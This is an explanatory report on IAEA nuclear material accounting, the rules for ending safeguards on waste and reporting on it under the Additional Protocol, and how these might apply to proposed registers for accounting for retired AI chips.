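# Nuclear waste declarations and end-of-life accounting for retired AI chips

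## Material accounts, waste and AI chips: the background

Nuclear material accountancy tracks how much uranium, plutonium and thorium a state holds, where it is, and where any material the state no longer holds has gone. States keep the records, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, check them. Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would apply a similar method to AI chips, also called accelerators. These are processors, such as Nvidia's H100, built to train or run AI models in data centers.

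Both kinds of account are vulnerable when items leave them. When plutonium goes into waste drums, or chips fail and their owners sell or scrap them, somebody removes the entry from the list, and routine counts no longer include it. An inventory is therefore only as reliable as its record of what has left it. A state that writes off a kilogram of plutonium or a thousand processors, but secretly keeps them, will pass any count of what remains on the list.

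The nuclear system has had rules on accounting for waste for decades. The IAEA can end its checks on material that has become too dilute or too hard to recover. States that also have an Additional Protocol, a later and wider agreement, must still report on some of the resulting waste. For AI chips, there are national export controls and various proposals.

### What inspectors check

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each of these states does so by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as an agreement covering all source and special fissionable material (roughly, uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all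 peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. Older agreements covered only particular supplies of material or equipment. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept safeguards, though each has voluntarily offered civilian material or plants for inspection.

Nuclear material accounting begins with the plant operator, who divides the site into material balance areas, zones where staff can measure everything that crosses the boundary and, when necessary, everything inside. The state passes the operator's figures to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, then check the material itself. They rarely measure all of it. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) explains that they often pick items at random and count them,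 read their tags, weigh them or take radiation readings, and that at some plants they send samples to the agency's laboratories. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits, so inspectors have less material to measure again.

The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material would matter. This is the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive: 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium of lower enrichment. These amounts allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction.

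### The material balance

At the end of each accounting period the operator takes stock and closes the balance:

*opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock = material unaccounted for*

The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. The closing stock is what staff actually find.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 50 kg as product and sends 5 kg to waste. The books show 120 + 40 − 50 − 5 = 105 kg, but staff measure 103 kg. The 2 kg unaccounted for is a quarter of a significant quantity. If the operator records the waste as 7 kg instead of 5 kg, the books show 103 kg and the balance closes at zero, even though the same 2 kg is missing.

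Inspectors can check the opening and closing stocks by visiting the storeroom. Many decreases also appear in another plant's records. When one plant ships material to another, the IAEA matches the shipment against the receipt, both within a state and across borders. Other decreases have no receiving plant to record a matching increase. Material may decay, burn up in a reactor or be destroyed in an accident, or the operator may record a measured discard, which is material that staff have measured or estimated, sent to waste and removed from the accounts. The evidence for a measured discard is the operator's measurements and any checks inspectors made before the waste became inaccessible.

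### Bulk material and countable items

Whether 2 missing kilograms are alarming depends a good deal on the form of the material.

Much nuclear material is powder, solution or scrap. The IAEA describes material as being in bulk form when a plant handles it loose, so that staff can split it, combine it, repackage it or change its chemistry. Every weighing and every sample carries some error, and residue stays behind in pipes and equipment. A bulk account will therefore almost never close at exactly zero, and sometimes it shows an apparent gain. The operator, the state and the IAEA each test whether ordinary measurement error could explain the difference. The agency's rules of the 1960s, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, already made this allowance by requiring a state to report unexplained losses once they exceeded the normal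 operating and handling losses that the IAEA had accepted for that plant.

These errors can be large. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when different kinds of plant close a balance, expressed as one standard deviation. It is 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. If 2,000 kg of plutonium pass through a reprocessing plant between two stocktakings, 1 percent is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. The expected uncertainty rises to 4 percent for a separate scrap store and 25 percent for a separate waste store. Measurement is therefore least accurate for waste, which is material on its way out of the accounts. The agency set these values in the 1970s from operating experience, and a modern plant may well do better.

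Fuel assemblies at an ordinary power reactor, by contrast, are discrete objects, each with its own identification, and nobody is supposed to open or divide them. In an item account like this, every object should be either present or recorded as having left, so the remainder should be zero. If the books list 400 assemblies and inspectors find 399, measurement error cannot explain the gap. Somebody has either moved an assembly or made a mistake in the books, and investigators check the records until they know which.

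Item accounting is also open to fraud. An operator can replace a fuel assembly with a dummy or remove some of the fuel pins from a real one, so inspectors take radiation readings from the objects they count.

### Why the Additional Protocol was added in 1997

The checks described so far apply to what a state has declared, and their limits became clear in 1991. According to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, the discovery that safeguards had failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapon programme dismayed the whole nonproliferation community. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* records that Iraq pursued part of the programme at inspected facilities, in buildings next to the ones under inspection.

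On paper, the comprehensive agreement had never been limited to declared material, but in practice inspectors worked plant by plant and did not look elsewhere in the country. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, the agency's own account of the episode, concludes from both Iraq and North Korea that safeguards had worked well on declared material but were poorly equipped to find anything else. IAEA documents describe this as the difference between correctness (whether the entries in a declaration are true) and completeness (whether anything is missing).

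At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. Some of its measures needed no new law, because the agency could already ask for earlier information on the design of plants, take environmental samples and use satellite images. Others needed new consent from states, above all the duty to provide information about, and access to, every part of the nuclear fuel cycle from mines to waste. Those measures went into the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which the agency's Board of Governors approved in May 1997.

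A state can choose whether to conclude an Additional Protocol, but if it has a comprehensive agreement and concludes one, it must accept the whole text. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 137 of 188 non-nuclear-armed states had both instruments in force at the end of 2024. Another 47 had only the comprehensive agreement, and four had neither.

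Comprehensive agreements seem to have worked better with Additional Protocols than without them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure where both were in place. Comprehensive agreements alone had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although the weapon programmes concerned were all discovered, or ended, before they produced a weapon. This evidence is encouraging but fairly thin, because Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation under the stronger system, and the count would not include undiscovered failures.

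False write-offs are a problem of both correctness and completeness. While plutonium is in the accounts, inspectors know which room to visit and what they should find there. Once the operator falsely writes it off as waste, it becomes undeclared material, and somebody has to search for it.

### Why some proposals would count chips

Baker studied what the nuclear record might imply about AI. The paper concentrates on the training of models on thousands of specialised chips, because that seems easier to verify than most other AI work and is growing in importance. One of its sample rules would halt a training run if the model's ability to mount cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective test. Another would require certain training measures, such as training against adversarial inputs, for any large model used in an autonomous weapon.

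Inspectors can enforce rules like these only on chips they know about. Baker prefers to check compliance using mechanisms on the chips, and inspectors would have to visit data centers to confirm that the mechanisms are present and intact. A government or company with a second, undeclared stock of chips could use it for forbidden training while the declared sites passed every inspection. This risk explains the interest in accounting for chips. An appendix to the paper considers how inspectors might detect efforts to send advanced chips to undeclared locations, to host them there, or to tamper with their design at known locations.

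Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties of such a system are ones that states managed in nuclear arms control. States disclosed the locations of nuclear power plants and even missile bases, and by rough calculation, inspecting data centers would directly cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. But the conclusion depends on preparations that still had to be made in 2023, chiefly ways to inspect a chip without exposing its software and data. Baker also concedes that states are probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, and that the cost estimate holds only if ordinary commercial chips cannot be used to get around the rules.

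Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are discrete items. Nobody can dissolve half a chip in a tank or blend it with another, and a chip that carries its own identifier can be tracked from owner to owner. A chip register, which lists chips by identifier, type, owner and location, would therefore be an item account, and its remainder should be zero. If a company starts the year with 10,000 chips on the register, buys 1,200 and records 900 as sold or scrapped, inspectors should find 10,300. If they find 10,240, then 60 chips are missing, and the inspectors can use the register to identify them.

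The same arithmetic can't show whether the 900 chips recorded as scrapped were actually scrapped. If the company scrapped only 800 and moved the other 100 to an unlisted building, inspectors would still find 10,300 and the account would still balance. Item accounting has the advantage of removing measurement error, but the recorded exits are still only as reliable as the evidence for them.

A simple count also doesn't show how much computing capacity the chips provide, because chips differ greatly in performance. Analysts commonly express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same amount. Six hundred chips with half the capacity of an H100 each make 300 H100-equivalents. The conversion depends on what is measured, because a chip far slower than an H100 at raw arithmetic may be closer to it on work limited by memory speed. A register would therefore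 need both the number of chips, to check that all are present, and their H100-equivalents, to judge how much a gap matters. Nuclear accounting has an agreed threshold for judging gaps, called the significant quantity, but no international agreement sets one for computing.

### No chip declaration is in force

As of December 2026, no international agreement in force requires states to declare their AI chips. The diplomacy of November 2026 came closer to the subject than most, but it produced no such requirement.

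After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that month, President Trump announced that the two had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that no details had followed on what the guardrails would contain or how they would apply. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A state could honour that understanding without disclosing any chips. The two governments had also discussed an emergency channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that it was not yet operating on the eve of the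 summit.

The accord reported by VOA commits the United States and nine other signatories, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA describes a shared security framework for supply chains but does not mention a national count of chips.

The existing binding rules on chips are export controls. In November 2026, the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under US licence. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened access further, including access to chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. These are US rules on who may buy or rent US chips, and they do not require either country to tell an international body which chips it holds or has thrown away.

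## How safeguards end on nuclear waste

A state cannot take plutonium out of its accounts simply by calling it waste. The IAEA must first determine that the material "has been consumed", that dilution has left it "no longer usable for any nuclear activity" that matters to safeguards, or that it "has become practicably irrecoverable". These three grounds come from paragraph 11 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's 1972 model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*, by Fattah and Khlebnikov, quotes the paragraph in full.

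Consumption is the easy case, because a reactor splits uranium atoms and those atoms no longer exist. Diluted or irrecoverable material still exists, so somebody has to judge whether anyone could recover it, and that judgment can change. According to the IAEA, safeguards can end on material scattered into the environment by a reactor accident, but they may apply again if clean-up crews collect the contaminated soil and debris.

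### The search for workable criteria

Paragraph 11 doesn't specify a concentration below which plutonium counts as diluted, or a cost above which recovery stops being practicable. In September 1988, the IAEA convened an advisory group in Vienna, with participants from 17 countries, to discuss the problem.

Moran (1988), in *Report of Foreign Travel*, records that every country wanted a smaller group of consultants to set the conditions for ending safeguards on waste, but the countries could not agree on what those conditions should take into account. France and West Germany wanted safeguards to end as early as possible in the handling of waste, with separate criteria for each plant. Moran thought they wanted to limit the burden on their own plants. That is one side's view, since Moran was a technical adviser to the US delegation, which argued for further study before anyone set criteria.

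Linsley and Fattah report in *The interface between nuclear safeguards and radioactive waste disposal* that the group recommended basing the criteria for ending safeguards on the type of waste, the nuclear material in it, its chemical and physical form, and whether it contained fission products, the highly radioactive remains of split atoms. The IAEA should also consider the total quantity and the planned method of disposal. The group recommended that safeguards on spent reactor fuel continue because, in its view, spent fuel does not become practicably irrecoverable even in a sealed repository deep underground.

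Further meetings in 1989 and 1990 produced technical criteria, although the experts disagreed about quantity limits. Most waste from the fuel cycle would have met the criteria. It was harder to decide what to do about waste that contained more nuclear material and had been bound into bitumen, cement or glass. Many waste managers thought safeguards should end by the time such waste was sealed in a repository, if not before, because it would still contain little nuclear material and would be very hard to reach. Others argued that people can recover nuclear material from any physical form if cost doesn't matter, and that new technology might later make recovery cheaper. In March 1994, when Linsley and Fattah's analysis was presented at an IAEA symposium, the safeguards department's formal position was still that some types of waste would have to stay under safeguards even after disposal.

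A few months later, in mid-1994, the IAEA adopted a policy that allowed more. According to *Termination of international safeguards on nuclear material discards*, an IAEA conference paper, the policy dealt mainly with conditioned waste from reprocessing, meaning waste that a plant has treated and bound into a stable form. Before safeguards could end, the agency had to approve how the waste was handled up to that point and determine that the type of waste, the form of conditioning and the concentration of nuclear material met specific criteria. It then asked the state storing the waste to give notice of any later movement or processing, so the policy looks like a compromise between the two camps.

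The policy was internal. Hogue, Moran and colleagues report in *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits* that its limits for unconditioned waste followed outside experts' recommendations. For conditioned waste, the experts had based their recommended limits on a formula that used cost to represent the effort of recovery.

### The economic test

The test is still based on cost. In its 2025 waste guidance, the IAEA treats nuclear material as practicably irrecoverable when producing similar material from scratch would cost less than recovering it from the waste. Suppose a kilogram of plutonium is scattered through several thousand drums of cemented waste. To recover it, a state would have to open the drums, crush the cement, dissolve it in acid and separate out the plutonium. If this would cost more than making a kilogram of plutonium in a reactor and extracting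 it from the fuel, the waste meets the test.

Waste can meet the test even when recovery is technically possible. The IAEA reasons that recovery would take so much time and money that a state would be unlikely to manage it unnoticed, and that a state would be more likely to get the same material another way. This partly answers the objection that a determined government would ignore the cost, because such a government would presumably still choose the easiest and least visible route, and the test is meant to ensure that waste isn't that route.

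There is less agreement on how wide the margin should be. According to Hogue and colleagues, the original aim was to make recovery from waste at least as unattractive as secret production from uranium ore or the diversion of similar material. Consultants who met at the IAEA in 2016 wanted recovery of plutonium and enriched uranium from waste to take ten times the effort of production from ore. For natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, they thought equal effort could be enough.

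The result of this comparison can also change over time. The IAEA's formal definition refers to the economics "at a certain point in time", and separation methods improve. Chemists can already recover plutonium from liquid high-level waste with newer techniques such as TRUEX, a solvent extraction process, although the work is not simple. Some states have considered separating long-lived elements from this waste to make it less toxic. The IAEA recognises that this would make it more likely that someone could acquire nuclear material from the waste.

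### Retained waste

Some material fails the test even though nobody has any present use for it. According to an IAEA working paper of July 1988, which Moran reprints, a state that considers recovery impracticable or undesirable for the time being consults the agency under paragraph 35 of INFCIRC/153 about suitable safeguards measures. The IAEA's lawyers had ruled that this paragraph does not allow the agency to end safeguards. The agency may only agree to different, and presumably lighter, measures.

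This material is called retained waste. It stays in storage and under safeguards, but the operator reports its transfer and then leaves it off the regular inventory list. A measured discard, by contrast, leaves the accounts because the IAEA has agreed to end safeguards on it.

The operator has to return retained waste to the main account at the value first recorded before anyone repacks it, moves it to another material balance area or discards it. If an operator transfers 300 grams of plutonium to retained waste and later decides to set it in cement, it returns to the account as 300 grams. If a new measurement then gives 340 grams, the operator enters the extra 40 grams as a separate change, so the correction stays visible in the records.

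The 1988 advisory group thought the IAEA should review the category and possibly abolish it. The category still exists, and the IAEA describes several uses for it. A plant may keep finished drums in this category until it has enough to request termination for a whole batch. A state may also keep waste in it until the state has built a repository that will be under safeguards.

### From plan to removal from the books

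The IAEA advises states to start discussing termination before they condition any waste, and ideally before they produce it. The state describes what the final waste will be made of, how much nuclear material it will contain, how evenly that material will be spread, and what chemical form it will take. The state and the IAEA agree on a plan for treatment and packaging and on how the plant will keep its nuclear material accounts.

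They also have to agree on which mass to use to calculate the concentration. Five grams of plutonium in 100 kg of waste is 50 grams per tonne. If the plant mixes in 400 kg of cement and includes it in the mass, the same plutonium comes to 10 grams per tonne.

The parties usually record the arrangements in the facility attachment, which describes how the IAEA carries out safeguards at a particular plant. According to Radioactive Waste Management's *Geological Disposal* (2015), guidance from the UK body then planning the burial of such waste, an agreement reached before packaging can cover an entire waste stream, which avoids negotiating over each package or batch.

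The plant then conditions the waste and works out how much nuclear material has gone into it. The IAEA illustrates this with a glassmaking plant, one of nine fictional cases in its guidance that draw on real experience. The plant receives acidic liquid waste from reprocessing that is about 0.01 percent uranium and plutonium by mass. The tanks of liquid have been stored under seal as retained waste, and the operator returns them to the full accounts before shipping them to the plant.

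Once the liquid has become glass, the plutonium is hard to measure directly, so the plant uses curium as a tracer. Staff take a sample from the input tank and find the ratio of curium to uranium and plutonium. They pour the molten glass into canisters, and a monitor counts the neutrons from the curium-244 in each one. If the sample shows half a gram of plutonium for every gram of curium, and the neutron count implies 30 grams of curium in a canister, that canister contains about 15 grams of plutonium. Because the method depends on the tank sample, the IAEA stresses the need to know what goes into a process that spreads material through glass or concrete.

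Each month the state in this example asks the IAEA to end safeguards on the finished canisters, and sends it the physical characteristics of the glass, the concentrations and the total amount of nuclear material. The IAEA may verify this information before it decides. If it approves, it notifies the state, staff remove any seals and return them to the agency, and the canisters go into an interim store. The state reports an inventory change that removes the material from the plant's accounts. Safety regulators still control the canisters as dangerous radioactive waste, but the canisters no longer appear in the nuclear material inventory that inspectors verify.

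### Why harder recovery permits a higher concentration

The acceptable concentration depends heavily on the form of the waste. The IAEA uses six categories, roughly in order of how hard it would be to get the nuclear material out:

- **Unconditioned waste**, such as contaminated equipment or loose rubble, has nothing binding it and therefore the lowest limit. If a plant has already washed the waste repeatedly with strong acid, the limit is higher, because whatever remains has resisted the usual method of recovery.
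- **Overpacked, compacted or similarly treated waste** sits in a drum or box, often after a press has crushed it or an incinerator has reduced it to ash. Recovery takes moderately more effort.
- **Macroencapsulated waste** consists of pieces from a few millimetres to tens of centimetres across, set in cement, bitumen or plastic. Someone could crush the block and separate the pieces. Metal fuel cladding, for instance, is about twice as dense as the cement around it.
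- **Microencapsulated waste** has grains only thousandths of a millimetre across, spread through cement, plastic or metal. Grinding is not enough, and the whole block has to be dissolved.
- **Vitrified waste** is glass that holds the material at, or nearly at, the level of single atoms. Recovery takes something as aggressive as hot hydrofluoric acid.
- **Ceramic waste** has the radioactive elements built into its crystals, and recovery generally means dissolving all of it.

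Someone seeking plutonium would judge waste as a miner judges ore, by the cost of recovering each gram. That is the cost of processing a tonne of waste divided by the grams of plutonium in it. If glass costs ten times as much to process as loose rubbish, it can contain ten times as much plutonium per tonne without being more attractive. The limit is higher still if the waste is so radioactive that recovery would need a hot cell, a heavily shielded room where staff handle material by remote control.

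Hogue and colleagues tried to turn this reasoning into a formula. Their results are a proposal and not the IAEA's limits, but they show how the pieces fit together:

*T = c × W × Σ (k × E × H × V)*

*T* is the highest concentration at which safeguards could end, in grams per tonne. *W* is the mass of nuclear material in one significant quantity. The sum covers five recovery steps: opening the container, crushing, dissolving, chemical separation and conversion to an oxide. For each step, *E* is the effort compared with uranium ore, which scores 100, *k* is the step's share of the total work, *H* allows for radiation and *V* allows for changes in volume. The constant *c* is set so that *T* for ore is 1,000 grams of natural uranium per tonne.

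Waste in cement differs from ore only at the first step, where workers have to cut the container away. This step scores 200 but accounts for 5 percent of the work, so the total is 105, compared with 100 for ore. The limit for natural uranium is therefore 1,050 grams per tonne. For uranium enriched to 5 percent, one significant quantity is 1,500 kg of uranium (75 kg of uranium-235 divided by 0.05), so the limit falls to about 160 grams per tonne.

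| Waste form | Natural uranium (g/t) | Uranium at 5% (g/t) | Uranium at 90% (g/t) | Plutonium (g/t) | Waste containing one significant quantity at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore, for reference | 1,000 | – | – | – | 10,000 t |
| Unconditioned combustible waste | 350 | 50 | 1 | – | 29,000 t |
| Waste in cement | 1,050 | 160 | 3 | – | 9,500 t |
| High-level waste in ceramic | – | 4,160 | 80 | 22 | 360 t |

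Combustible waste has a lower limit than ore because burning reduces a tonne of it to 100 kg of ash or less, which leaves far less material for the later steps. The high limit for ceramic comes mostly from radiation. Hogue and colleagues assumed that having to work in a hot cell multiplies the effort by 20, whereas without the radiation the ceramic would be only about one and a half times as hard to process as cement. Over the long term, the ceramic becomes easier to process because the radiation fades. Caesium-137, one of the main sources of that radiation, has a half-life of 30 years, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

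Specialists at four US institutions estimated the scores from experience, and Hogue and colleagues expected to revise them. The formula leaves out the tenfold margin that the 2016 consultants wanted. Including it would cut the limit for plutonium in ceramic from 22 to roughly 2 grams per tonne.

### Euratom's different line

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own safeguards inspectorate and has not followed the IAEA's approach. In 1994 Linsley and Fattah noted that Euratom did not allow safeguards to be terminated at all. By 2015, when the United Kingdom was still under Euratom's rules, Radioactive Waste Management considered it good practice to end safeguards on waste bound for geological disposal.

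At the 2016 consultants' meeting, European Commission representatives explained when Euratom ended safeguards on waste, according to Hogue and colleagues. Waste stayed under safeguards unless its concentration of nuclear material was lower than that of the uranium ore entering the fuel cycle, which a 1960 regulation put at 1,000 grams per tonne or more. Euratom derived its limits for enriched uranium and plutonium from their significant quantities. If it scaled them in strict proportion, the plutonium limit would be 0.8 grams per tonne, because 8 kg of plutonium counts for as much as 10,000 kg of natural uranium. The limits did not depend on the form of the waste, so plutonium in ceramic had the same limit as plutonium on a discarded glove. Euratom's criteria were easier to apply, but they did not take conditioning into account. These criteria applied under a 2005 regulation, and later rules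 may differ.

### The cap on unconditioned waste

A concentration limit does not limit the total amount of nuclear material in the waste. Ten thousand tonnes of rubble with 1 gram of plutonium per tonne contain 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore usually also agrees with the state on a cap on the total for unconditioned waste, which has no engineered barrier to recovery. The cap may be a percentage of the plant's inventory or throughput, a percentage of a significant quantity for each type of material across the whole state, or both.

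Another of the IAEA's fictional cases shows why the cap is needed. A state is clearing the site of a former uranium enrichment plant whose nuclear accounts are already closed. Surveyors then find more than 40,000 tonnes of contaminated soil that the buildings had hidden. The soil contains an estimated 4,000 kg of uranium enriched to at most 4 percent. That is about 100 grams per tonne of soil, and the total equals roughly 0.25 percent of what the plant could produce in a year.

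The IAEA takes its own samples, which agree with the operator's findings. It advises the state to declare the uranium as an accidental gain, an entry for found material that was not in the books, and then to request termination of safeguards. A conveyor belt with radiation detectors sorts the soil at 10 becquerels per gram, below which the state's regulators can release it. The more active soil goes into containers for disposal as low-level waste, and the state requests termination for it as overpacked waste. The less active soil, about 70 percent of the total, can go to landfill as unconditioned waste.

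Seventy percent of 4,000 kg is 2,800 kg. At 4 percent enrichment, this contains 112 kg of uranium-235, or about 1.5 significant quantities. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes the cleaner soil contains as much uranium per tonne as the rest.

At 100 grams of uranium per tonne, someone would have to process 18,750 tonnes of soil to collect one significant quantity, and would then have to enrich the uranium much further to use it in a weapon. If soil took as much effort to process as ore, Hogue and colleagues' formula would put the limit for 4 percent enriched uranium at about 190 grams per tonne, so the soil would probably qualify for termination on concentration alone. Ten times as much soil would also qualify, because the limit doesn't depend on the total amount. In the IAEA's case, the landfill soil is therefore subject to restrictions on its flow and a fixed cap on the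 total, although the IAEA gives no figure for the cap. Inspectors make random checks and share data with the state, and the two sides review termination every month.

The operator in this case proposed mixing the more active soil with cleaner soil until all of it could go to landfill. The state's authority refused on environmental grounds because it considered the dilution unnecessary. Safeguards do not seem to rule out dilution in general. In another IAEA case, a state mixes uranium salts from an old bottle into concrete until the concentration is low enough to terminate safeguards. In a third, workers repack 39 contaminated items with less active waste, producing four drums that qualify for termination.

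Dilution of this kind makes recovery more expensive, so it is consistent with the economic test. But it also increases the volume of waste, which raises disposal costs, and some states have laws that require them to keep waste volumes down. A state that already plans a repository under safeguards may find it cheaper to keep its waste concentrated and never request termination of safeguards.

### The four conditions on conditioned waste

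For conditioned waste the IAEA's current practice generally includes four conditions, which the parties usually write into the facility attachment or another agreed document:

- The state has told the IAEA where the waste is stored at the time of termination.
- The state has agreed to report any later transfer to another location without delay.
- The state has agreed to tell the IAEA in advance if it plans any chemical or physical processing to recover the nuclear material.
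- The state has agreed to re-apply safeguards before that processing starts.

Together, these conditions make termination reversible. The economic test assesses the waste on one date. If a state later finds recovery worthwhile, the material should be back under safeguards before extraction begins, but this depends on the state reporting its own plans.

Accounts differ on how much reporting continues after safeguards end. Hogue and colleagues wrote in 2018 that in a state with only a comprehensive agreement, reporting and verification both stop once the material leaves the inventory. The IAEA's conditions imply that some reporting continues, at least for conditioned waste. The accounts probably differ because these duties come from arrangements for particular plants rather than from the model agreement. A state with an Additional Protocol has a separate duty to report on some intermediate-level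 and high-level waste after termination, and inspectors may be able to visit that waste.

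## What the Additional Protocol asks states to report about waste

Article 2.a.(viii) of the Model Additional Protocol, which consists of two sentences, requires states to report on waste after safeguards on it end. States conclude their own protocols but follow the model closely. For example, the protocol that 13 European Union countries and Euratom concluded with the IAEA describes the waste in the same words as the protocol the United States signed in 1998. The US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) explains the US protocol article by article.

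Under the article, a state must provide information on "the location or further processing of intermediate or high-level waste" if the waste contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, and if the IAEA has terminated safeguards on it under paragraph 11 of the safeguards agreement.

### Which waste the article covers

Intermediate-level and high-level waste are the two most radioactive classes of waste. Glass canisters from reprocessing are high-level waste, and cemented fuel cladding is usually intermediate-level. Contaminated gloves, soil and rubble are mostly low-level waste, which a state doesn't have to report under this article, regardless of quantity.

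The article is further limited to waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) or uranium-233, an isotope that reactors breed from thorium. All three materials could go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment. The article does not cover waste that contains only natural uranium, low-enriched uranium or thorium. The soil at the IAEA's fictional enrichment plant would be excluded both because it was at most low-level waste and because its uranium was low-enriched.

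The article sets no minimum quantity, so it covers a drum containing a tenth of a gram of plutonium if the drum is intermediate-level waste and safeguards on it have ended. Some other items in the same list do have minimums. For example, a state reports its stocks of partly refined uranium only above set tonnages.

Because of that last condition, the article applies only to material that has already left ordinary accounting. Suppose a plant has 300 glass canisters on which safeguards have ended and 40 more that await the IAEA's decision. The article covers only the 300. The other 40 are still under safeguards, so the state accounts for them under its safeguards agreement and inspectors can verify them like any other nuclear material. The same is true of retained waste and spent fuel.

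Waste that never entered safeguards is also outside the article, because the IAEA had no safeguards on it to terminate. A state with a comprehensive agreement should have little such waste, but a nuclear-weapon state may have more. The State Department acknowledges in its analysis that the United States will have nuclear material outside both of its agreements with the IAEA, and that the agency knows and accepts this. The US protocol also allows the United States to exclude any location where access would expose activities "with direct national security significance".

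### What counts as further processing

The article's second sentence excludes repackaging and further conditioning "not involving the separation of elements" from processing, when the purpose is storage or disposal. An operator can therefore put corroded drums inside new ones or solidify loose sludge in cement without the state having to report either as processing, but the state must give notice if the operator dissolves the cement and extracts the plutonium.

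The operator's motive does not affect whether a state has to report waste processing. Suppose a state plans to dissolve old cemented waste and remove the americium, a radioactive metal, so that the rest is easier to bury. Even if the state has no interest in the plutonium, it has to report the work because the work separates elements. This rule seems sensible, because plutonium in solution is much closer to recovery than plutonium in a block of cement.

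Burning is harder to classify. Carbon and hydrogen leave as gas, and the plutonium is concentrated in a much smaller mass of ash. One could argue that this separates elements, but a waste manager would probably call it conditioning. On that reading, a state could make this waste more attractive for recovery without giving notice under the protocol, because the exclusion depends on whether elements are separated, regardless of how concentrated the plutonium becomes.

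The exclusion for repackaging can also make waste harder to trace. If workers move waste into new containers, the container numbers that the IAEA received at termination may no longer match any in the store. An inspector would then need the operator's own records to connect the old containers with the new ones.

### The two deadlines

Under Article 3.e, a state must report further processing 180 days before it happens and, by 15 May each year, any changes of location during the previous calendar year.

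If a state plans to start dissolving waste on 1 March 2028, its report is due by 3 September 2027, about six months earlier. But if it moves waste to another store on 2 January 2027, the report is not due until 15 May 2028, more than 16 months after the move. The report on a move on 31 December 2027 is due the same day, about four and a half months after the move.

Moving waste does not by itself make plutonium easier to extract, which may be why a late report is acceptable. Advance notice of processing gives the state and the IAEA about six months to agree on how safeguards will apply again. When safeguards on conditioned waste are terminated, the state usually also promises the IAEA that it will report transfers without delay, so the IAEA should often learn of a move well before the protocol's deadline.

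Article 2 obliges a state to provide information on the waste's location, but Article 3 sets no deadline for doing so if the waste is never moved or processed. Article 3.a lists what a state must provide within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and both the European and the American versions omit the waste item from that list. This may matter little for recent terminations, because the state will normally have told the IAEA at the time where the waste was. It could matter more for waste that left the accounts decades ago under looser arrangements.

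There is a similar gap in later years. For most other items, a state whose information has not changed must say so in its annual update. Article 3.b imposes this duty only for the items in its opening list, which does not include waste. If the IAEA receives no waste entry by 15 May, either no waste has moved or the state has failed to report a move.

### The broader draft of 1996

The IAEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff, had proposed a much wider article. The Board of Governors received the draft in May 1996, and Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, reprint it with the Secretariat's explanations. The final text differs in several ways:

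| | Secretariat's proposal, May 1996 | Final text, May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Waste covered | Any waste containing nuclear material on which safeguards have ended, except waste released into the environment | Only intermediate-level and high-level waste containing plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 |
| Change of location | Report 180 days before the move | Report by 15 May of the following year |
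| Further processing | Report 180 days before, with no stated exceptions | Report 180 days before, except for repackaging and for conditioning that separates no elements |

The Secretariat wanted fuller information on all the material in a state that could have a nuclear use, including uranium ore and material exempt from safeguards, so that it could check whether the state's holdings were consistent with its declared nuclear programme. But from the start it ruled out full accounting for these materials. States would not have to measure them for the declaration, take physical inventories or close material balances, and they could give estimates where they had no measurements.

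It also thought the IAEA might already have the right to demand reports on the recovery of nuclear material from waste, and it asked for new legal authority without giving up that claim. A state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement therefore can't safely assume that it may process such waste without telling the agency.

In June 1996 the Board set up a committee, open to all member states, to negotiate the protocol. According to the IAEA, 61 states attended the first meetings that July and went through the draft article by article. After the committee met again for two weeks in October, the IAEA reported that much work remained on the passages still in brackets, which usually mark disputed wording. Even so, the committee finished by April 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* attributes this speed to the fairly complete draft the negotiators started with.

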